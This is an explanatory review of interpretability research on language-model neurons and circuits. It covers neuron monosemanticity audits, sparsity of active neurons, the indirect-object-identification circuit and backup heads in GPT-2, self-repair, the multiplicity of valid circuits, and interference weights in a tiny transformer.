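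On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Two words would be enough to describe a neuron that fired equally for every V, but if this one responds more strongly to Vs on cats and cars, a full description has to include that. The V-shape label also fits cat legs less obviously than cat faces.

A word like "pointed" might fit whatever the neuron does. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists a dobermann's face among the things that don't excite the neuron, which seems to support the label. But breed standards compare a dobermann's head to a blunt wedge, so the label would also have seemed right if the neuron had fired for it.

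### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron grows offshoots in related directions, and these can grow offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

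Superposition also puts several things into one neuron, but for nearly the opposite reason. It groups things because they rarely interfere, so many groupings would work about equally well, and which one the network learns is close to arbitrary. If superposition is responsible, a network trained from another random start should usually group different things, whereas recursive generalization should produce similar groupings each time, with the intermediate steps visible during training. Cammarata looked for such steps by retraining the original InceptionV1 and following the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that their responses spread to neighbouring things in a reasonable way.

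A family of related meanings usually has a shorter description than a random collection, because each new member can be described by its difference from an earlier one. But this works only if "related" has some limit. An analyst can link cats to cars through jaguars, and with enough links can connect almost any two things. The evidence therefore has to come from watching the neuron change, not from finding a plausible chain afterwards.

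Cammarata also withdraws the best-known circuit for superposition in a trained network, which he and Olah found in 2019. A car feature in one layer of InceptionV1 seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next, as if the network were storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads out that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that seems to store a feature this way. This removes one reason for thinking that large networks rely heavily on superposition, but it doesn't affect the evidence from toy models, where superposition is easy to verify.

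Part of his account supports the training view. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames this partly on the architecture, which overloaded the later layers. He trained a version with now-standard improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars. They didn't pack unrelated things together, although superposition would suggest that they should.

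This is close to the experiment that would decide between the training view and its rivals, because the task stays the same while the network changes. However, Cammarata's idea of a readable neuron also changed between the two studies. The result would be more convincing if several people rated neurons from both networks without knowing which network each came from.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The most quoted numbers come from language models. The 2023 figure comes from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, published as *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

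| Network and year | Sample | Judge | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4, which had to predict activations from a written description | A correlation of at least 0.7 between predicted and real activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | Cammarata, with current AI tools | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | Cammarata and colleagues, with current AI tools | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

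Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues did not yet understand the other 2 to 4%.

The first two rows describe the same weights, so the whole difference comes from the analysis. Chance can't explain it, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. But the tools and the criterion both changed. In 2023, a description had to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. In the newer audit, the things that activate the neuron had to belong together. "Sea voyages" might be a fair summary of a neuron and still predict its activations badly. One way to separate the two changes would be to score descriptions of the same 500 neurons by the 2023 test.

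The Qwen3 audit counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate poles. GPT-2's activations can hardly go below zero, but a neuron in Qwen3 multiplies two readings of its input, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron with one clear job on the positive side and an unrelated one on the negative side counts as two clean poles, although it would be polysemantic in a count of whole neurons. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles. Splitting neurons by sign is reasonable because it adds almost nothing to the length of the description, but it makes the 90% hard to compare with either figure for GPT-2. *I Can See Everything* also warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison.

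The share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the judge ignores it. One neuron in Cammarata's essay fires strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Considering only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share at about 97%, based on fairly small samples. He warns against treating any such score as precise, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

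Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Among other reactions, an OpenAI employee suggested that this might be a major moment in scientific history. *The Beauty of Something Grown* takes the view that Cammarata could be right about the finding and wrong about what it means.

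The definition matters less if we only want to know whether neurons are arbitrary bundles. The audits are fairly encouraging on that question, because even a generous judge should struggle to find one theme in academic citations, web requests and Korean text, the mixture that Bricken and colleagues found in their small transformer. A rater in that study gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But the definition matters a great deal if we want a short and faithful description, because a theme that leaves most activations unexplained isn't faithful.

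### A concept or a generous label

A label based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly will naturally fit those inputs. To show that the label names a real concept, a researcher has to choose it first and then test it on new inputs for which the alternative labels predict a different response. A pointed cat face is no use for testing 4e:55, because "V shape" and "cats and cars" both predict that the neuron will fire. A plain V drawn in ink and a photograph of a round-faced cat are better tests. If the neuron fires about as strongly for the drawing as for the pointed cat face, and doesn't fire for the round-faced cat, "V shape" is the right description. If it fires weakly for both, the right description is some mixture of the two labels.

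One of Cammarata's examples comes close to passing such a test. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly for "pr", but also for some web addresses in Base64 and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too. A loose label would be unlikely to fit these cases by luck, because he chose the label before he could see the matching letters.

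The judge needs testing as well. Someone could take two neurons with known, unrelated functions, add their activations together and show the judge the result as a single neuron. If the judge finds one main meaning for these combined neurons nearly as often as for real ones, the audit is weak evidence about the network. The high scores that Heap and colleagues got from random transformers are a reason to worry about this.

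Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a concept that is there. A reply to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks entropy. The inputs would look unrelated to a researcher who knows little thermodynamics, but a physicist would recognise the concept. Testing predictions helps here too, because an unfamiliar concept can still be used to predict new activations once someone has found the right words for it.

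In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran several such tests on descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The descriptions came from AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron before describing it. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. If a neuron fired only for Colorado, the label "American places" would also do well against random text, and it would take passages about Utah to show that the label is too broad.

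Their other two tests are harder to pass with a vague label. In one, they removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had simulated token by token from the description. When the neuron was firing strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could in principle repair. In the other, agents used the descriptions to write new text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description captures something that drives the neuron, but it may not capture everything, because a neuron that responds to two things can reach a record activation on just one of them.

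Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group its activations into "modes" by the job they do. Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many are, and has AI agents split a neuron's activations into separate meanings and repeatedly revise the explanation. In three open models, these longer explanations matched the real activations better than explanations written in a single pass. We would expect this if a single short label often leaves out something predictable, though the repeated revision may account for part of the gain.

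All these tests also depend on the texts researchers choose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Elhage and colleagues wanted to understand transformers partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs where such behaviour would appear, and a mode as rare as the tornadoes is easy to miss in a small sample.

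### How many neurons matter at once

A neuron with a clear meaning is of limited use if a network needs hundreds of thousands of them for every word. To test whether it does, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that each layer of the model selects for a token. Setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly justifies audits that ignore weak activations, though small effects can still add up across so many neurons.

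The result looks less tidy across models of different sizes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose.

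| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models are therefore cleaner in the proportion of neurons they need for a token, but messier in the total number. The total matters more for description length. Listing the neurons needed for one token would take about 35,000 bits for the smallest Gemma model and about a million for the largest, if any set of neurons could be active. These are upper limits, because neurons that tend to fire together can be described more briefly. So clear labels for single neurons don't guarantee a short account of even one prediction.

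Some of the sparsity in mixture-of-experts models may also come from the router. Expert neurons look unusually selective on the tokens that the router sends them, but in two models inneratom-ai found nearly the same selectivity after grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. Tigges and colleagues used a model that also has a shared expert, which processes every token, and they left that expert intact. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If one ranks all the neurons together, 12% are enough.

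Far fewer neurons can be enough for a narrower task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that handle subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's MLP layers are enough for this. The two results don't conflict, because choosing between two verb forms is only a small part of predicting a token.

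Neurons had looked much worse than SAE features as units for circuits, and Arora and colleagues attributed this largely to where researchers measured activity. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix called the down-projection to produce a vector that is added to the residual stream. Each number before that matrix belongs to one neuron, while each number after it is a coordinate of the stream, whose axes are arbitrary. If a single neuron is active and its output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), an analyst sees one active unit before the down-projection but four after it. The effect is far larger in Llama, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates. Measuring before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

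The remaining gap between neurons and SAE features came from the attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to the output. Removing neurons one at a time would be slow, so researchers usually estimate all the contributions at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. This can go wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose the output equals a neuron's activation up to a maximum of 1. If the activation is 3, a small change to it doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the neuron would take the output from 1 to 0. Errors like this push important neurons down the ranking, so the analyst has to include many unimportant ones to reach them. With a better attribution method, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

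This is strong evidence for the artifact view, at least for such tasks, because the circuits shrank while the model stayed the same. It also favours neurons over SAEs on description length, because the model's weights already specify the neurons, while an SAE adds a large dictionary to the description.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most labels describe the inputs that make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the neuron's output instead. Every MLP neuron has a fixed output vector and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream when it fires. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate these vectors into words, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

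One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, but its effect on the output is the same in both prompts. Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

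The 1% figure can't be compared with the audits either, because it concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, not everything that makes it fire. The John neuron's output can be described in one word, but a full description also has to include when the neuron fires. If it fires whenever the missing name is John, it depends on other parts of the network to identify which facts involve a John. Those facts follow no rule, and neither does the fact that balloons are made of rubber. Looking at outputs makes the neuron easier to interpret, but it doesn't shorten the description of the stored knowledge.

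Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. This could save analysts work, because layers that share a code can share most of one dictionary instead of each needing its own.

Neurons are also useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. These results show that the neurons' labels are at least partly accurate, but a detector can work well even if the labels miss most of what its neurons do.

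Nanda also doubts that researchers can rule out such gaps, even if they can make sense of some of what each neuron does. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a fanciful example in which a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks together form part of a plan to take over the world. Combinations are a real problem, because GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a list of single meanings doesn't show which pairs have a joint effect that neither neuron has alone. Llama's addition neurons are a milder case, since a correct label for each one would still leave out how their arrows add up to an answer.

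Recalling a fact can involve many neurons too. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could still see how the model reached its answer. But switching off any one of them would often have left the answer unchanged, so an analyst who relied on that test alone could have concluded that the neuron played no part.

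## Backup heads in GPT-2: redundancy and competing circuits

As with Shone and Dunlap's neurons, switching off an attention head may change little even if the head matters. Researchers found this in 2022 while tracing the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means supplying the missing name in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, gives the right name (here "Mary") a higher score than the other name in over 99% of such sentences. On average the right name's score is 3.56 higher, which makes that name about 35 times as likely.

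### Twenty-six heads for one missing name

A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 heads that carry out this rule. They worked backwards from the output, first replacing what each head sends directly to the output with what it sends in a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measuring how far the right name's lead fell. They then searched in the same way for the heads that feed the ones they had found.

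| Class of head | Number | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark "went" as the word that followed "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find "went" through that mark, which also gives the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", pick up this record and steer the name movers away from "John" |
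| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" but lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Normally add little, but take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong names stayed at 87% of its original size. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, GPT-2 should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead did not cause a similar increase.

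These 26 heads contain about 5.1 million weights, so a short description has to summarise what they do rather than just list them. The S-inhibition heads, for example, send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. If each signal counts as +1 when correct and −1 when reversed, the right name's lead is roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, with an average error of 7% of the normal lead. The account still has a large gap, because Wang and colleagues didn't analyse the MLP layers, and the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

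### When the name movers are missing

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail. The right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. They suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step, so the network learns to work without them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which weakens that evidence for the training view. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the correct token's score. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer that now contributed more. The rest came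 from late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score and now lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to a token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For the same head, it could offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

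Part of the compensation for a removed head requires no other head or neuron to change. Before the model computes its final scores, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the stream by 3%. The new score is 9.5/0.97, or 9.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this as a rough guide.

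Some MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair, in the same way as the late layers McGrath and colleagues studied. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron on each token restored at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, which would make it hard to describe.

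### A switch or a slope

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, but that the usual experiments hide it. Removing a part tests only one crude setting, so they varied the signal gradually. They paired IOI sentences that were identical except that the two names swapped roles, then shifted the activations of two name movers in steps from their normal values towards those from the partner sentence. The strength of the signal, λ, is 1 when the name movers are normal, 0 when they carry no information about which name is right, and −1 when they favour the wrong one.

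If a backup head switches on when the name movers fail, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. In seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested, it followed a straight line instead:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" and γ are constants for each head, and γ was negative in all seven. The weaker the name movers' signal, the more each of these heads supports the right name. This relation already holds in the undamaged model, and removing the name movers only makes it visible. The line fits well (a median R² of 0.97) between λ = 1 and λ = −1, but the response levels off beyond that range.

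This may also be partly why self-repair looks erratic. Replacing a head with its average activation amounts to using a different λ for each sentence, so the experimenters were unknowingly varying the strength of the intervention. For one of the two name movers, 40% of sentence pairs fell outside the range where the linear relationship holds, compared with 8% for the other.

Rushing and Nanda had already found that the backup heads do more than fill in for other heads. They sometimes move names in ordinary text, and they start to do so in IOI sentences if they receive the input that the name movers normally get.

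In many newer models, later layers oppose earlier ones even when nobody has removed any components. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output, roughly in proportion to the size of that output. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this can't explain its backup heads. In OLMo 7B, the cancellation was absent 5% of the way through training, appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger despite weight decay, unlike the memorised leftovers in the modular addition network, which disappeared with further training.

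### Why removing one part at a time misleads

Suppose either of two heads can give the right name a lead of 3, and the second adds only whatever part of that lead the first doesn't provide. Removing either head alone doesn't change the lead, but removing both reduces it by 3. An analyst who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the extent of this redundancy in GPT-2. Removing the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also prove that measurements of each head in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a head that does nothing. They therefore measure each head's importance with and without the name movers, and rank heads by the increase when the name movers are removed. This ranked a known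 backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about two thirds for the best method that used only the intact model. The backups did not stand out when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

Wang and colleagues had tested for such omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit were complete, the two should still behave alike. The 26 heads can form about 67 million different sets. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed little difference. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, a form of adversarial ablation, they found some for which the gap between the circuit and the model reached 87% of the normal lead. So even the 26-head circuit leaves out a good deal of what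 the model can use for this task.

### Many circuits that pass the same test

If several parts can do the same job, several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

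They found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, with no further reduction beyond four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

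Méloux and colleagues show that the tests are too lenient to single out one explanation. These numbers don't measure how complicated the networks are. The XOR network is simple, with only 18 connections in total. If ten connections in a network make no difference to the answer, an analyst can keep or drop each of them, so one mechanism yields 1,024 circuits that pass the test.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found competing circuits for IOI in GPT-2. They searched for sets of connections between heads and MLP layers that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were 100% accurate but shared only 96. In a set of 20 circuits, which averaged about 930 connections each, only 11 connections appeared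 in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model does the task through many distinct mechanisms that share few connections and are all active in normal operation. They argue mathematically that the output is roughly a sum of many small contributions, and that many different subsets of these have nearly the same total. But such a sum can be very simple. For example, "20 equal contributions, any ten of which are enough" fully describes an arrangement in which an analyst can choose ten contributions in 184,756 ways.

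A circuit can also pass the test without working the way the model does. Chen and colleagues found one with only three connections that picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) and on to the output. This head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. The circuit can probably solve the task because, with nothing to guide its attention, the head attends to every word equally. It therefore picks up "John" twice and "Mary" once, and lowers John's score more. In the intact model, the S-inhibition heads instead steer the name movers to "Mary".

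Circuits overlap more when the test is stricter. With a different search method, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Much of the apparent multiplicity therefore comes from using too loose a test, though most of the connections in the least similar pair still differed under the stricter one.

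The task may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of the same task, such as IOI with two people and with three. In each of the three models tested, circuits for some IOI variants failed on each other's sentences. A model may therefore use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. Conversely, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits for different tasks shared most of their heads and MLP layers, and that removing another task's circuit often hurt about as much as removing the task's own. Shared parts shorten a description of the whole model, but they make a list of parts a poor explanation of any single task. At the level of neurons, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that non-overlapping subsets of the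 same 12 neurons could often each change a model's answer.

### Copies or variants

Redundancy, sometimes taken as a sign that a network has no short description, supports that conclusion only if the redundant parts differ in ways that matter and follow no pattern. Exact copies would be evidence against it. A head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights, so describing ten identical heads would take 196,608 numbers and a note that there are ten copies, while ten unrelated heads would take nearly two million numbers. If nine of the heads each differed from the first in a tenth of their weights, the description would take about 374,000 numbers, plus a list of which weights differ.

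GPT-2's backup heads differ from one another. Of the eight, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second. Their responses to the loss of the name movers also vary in strength. Among the seven heads that follow Ahmad and colleagues' line, the steepest slope is 50 times the shallowest. Two of the four heads that most resemble name movers showed no measurable response, although all ten heads responded with a different choice of reference activations. Biologists call it "degeneracy" when structurally different parts perform the same function, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research that draws the same parallel for neural networks.

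Wang and colleagues thought that training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts look more redundant when researchers study only a fraction of what a model does. Two heads that both copy names in IOI sentences may do different things elsewhere, and a description of the whole model has to include those differences.

Still, the differences found so far are partly regular. One formula with two constants per head describes how seven heads respond to the name movers, and layer normalisation follows a single formula everywhere. This description is longer than "ten times" but far shorter than the heads' weights. But it covers only the heads' contribution to a choice between two names, and it doesn't show that their weights consist of a shared pattern with small changes. The best evidence here for the irreducible view is how much self-repair varies from token to token on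 ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues' account might explain that variation, but they tested it only on IOI and true-or-false questions.

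## Interference weights in a one-layer language model

The best descriptions of GPT-2's heads cover their behaviour in only one kind of sentence. The weights are the same in every sentence, so anyone who could read them directly would understand the whole network at once. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried this at Anthropic on a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million weights. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out layer normalisation, which makes the algebra below exact.

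### Multiplying out the paths

One part of a transformer writes to the residual stream through one matrix, and a later part reads from it through another. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these two matrices can be multiplied together. The entries of the product, called virtual weights, connect the two parts directly. Suppose the stream had two dimensions, the token "IN" wrote (1, 2) to it, and the score for "E" were 3 times the first number minus the second. The virtual weight from "IN" to "E" would be 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, so "IN" would directly add 1 to the score for "E" wherever it appeared.

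Turner and colleagues multiplied out every such path. They replaced the MLP's neurons with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, because the neurons are often polysemantic. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary and the 1,024 possible token positions.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
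| Feature to output score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Input to output score, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Input to input, setting a head's attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of weights in the network. But fewer than five million numbers, including those in the transcoder, determine all 331 million, so the network has not become more complicated.

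### Why a narrow stream creates unwanted connections

The residual stream has 256 dimensions, so at most 256 directions in it can be at right angles to each other, but the model uses it to represent thousands of tokens, features and outputs. Their directions therefore overlap, and a connection between any two of them also partly connects others.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) calls this weight superposition and works out the algebra. Let Vᵢⱼ be the ideal weight from input i to output j, meaning the weight the network would use if it had enough room. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the directions it uses for them, the virtual weight from input k to output l is

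the sum over all i and j of Vᵢⱼ (xᵢ · xₖ)(yⱼ · yₗ).

If all the directions were at right angles, every term except Vₖₗ would vanish. Otherwise each ideal weight adds to the other weights in proportion to both the input overlap and the output overlap. For example, suppose the ideal weight from "IN" to "E" is 10, a second token overlaps with "IN" by 0.3, and a second output overlaps with "E" by 0.4. The ideal weight then adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the weight between the second token and the second output, even if the two are unrelated. Millions of these contributions add up, and some of the sums can be large.

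*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) applies this idea to the toy model that stores features in superposition. That model can be seen as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. With five features arranged in a pentagon, the ideal circuit has five weights of 1 and twenty of 0. The virtual weights are instead five of 1, ten of 0.31 and ten of −0.81, so all twenty connections that should be absent are present, and half of them are nearly as strong as the real ones.

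Olah and colleagues also trained a larger toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice from different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both versions, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They therefore describe interference weights as "essentially noise". In a third toy model, which had to learn a more complicated circuit than copying, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not have separated them.

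Interference has competing definitions. One is the difference between each virtual weight and its ideal value, so a single weight can be partly real and partly noise. Turner and colleagues instead classify a whole weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. Their definition is easier to test because it doesn't require the ideal weights, which nobody knows for a real language model.

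### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the network's predictions, for better or worse. Turner and colleagues estimate it with the formula

effectiveness = ½ × the average of Varₚ(a).

For each token of text, a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the output scores, p is the network's probabilities for the next token, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of a under p. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the network's predictions with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. The result was averaged over 537 million tokens.

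For a weight w that leads straight to the score of one output j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² × the average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where s is the strength of the source (for a token, 1 if it is present and 0 if not). The probability pⱼ matters because raising the score of a hopeless candidate hardly changes the prediction. Suppose "IN" has a weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 10%, and a weight of 3 to one with a probability of 0.001%. Wherever "IN" appears, the smaller weight contributes ½ × 1 × 0.09 = 0.045, and the larger one ½ × 9 × 0.00001 = 0.000045. The smaller weight is a thousand times more effective.

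Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when someone removes the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The loss on a token is −ln of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, in units called nats. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss by

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if j is the right answer.

If the output of the weight of 1 in the earlier example is the right answer 10% of the time, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.065 in nine cases out of ten and raises it by 0.935 in the tenth, for an average rise of 0.035. The weight therefore helps overall, although it usually does harm. Most weights similarly help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a great deal of text to tell whether a weight helps overall. Turner and colleagues could measure this only for selected examples and random samples.

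### From "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, and the network can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". None of its three main paths makes that prediction alone. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. The network predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly.

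The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The extra term for a correct prediction in the helpfulness formula therefore never applies. Because the weight is positive, the remaining logarithm is always negative, so removing the weight could only have lowered the training loss. Elhage and colleagues had noted that this direct path uses only the current token, so it can learn at most which tokens tend to follow which. No pattern in the data could justify a large positive weight here. Turner and colleagues attribute it to weight superposition, since a large weight would have had no benefit if training could have set each virtual weight separately.

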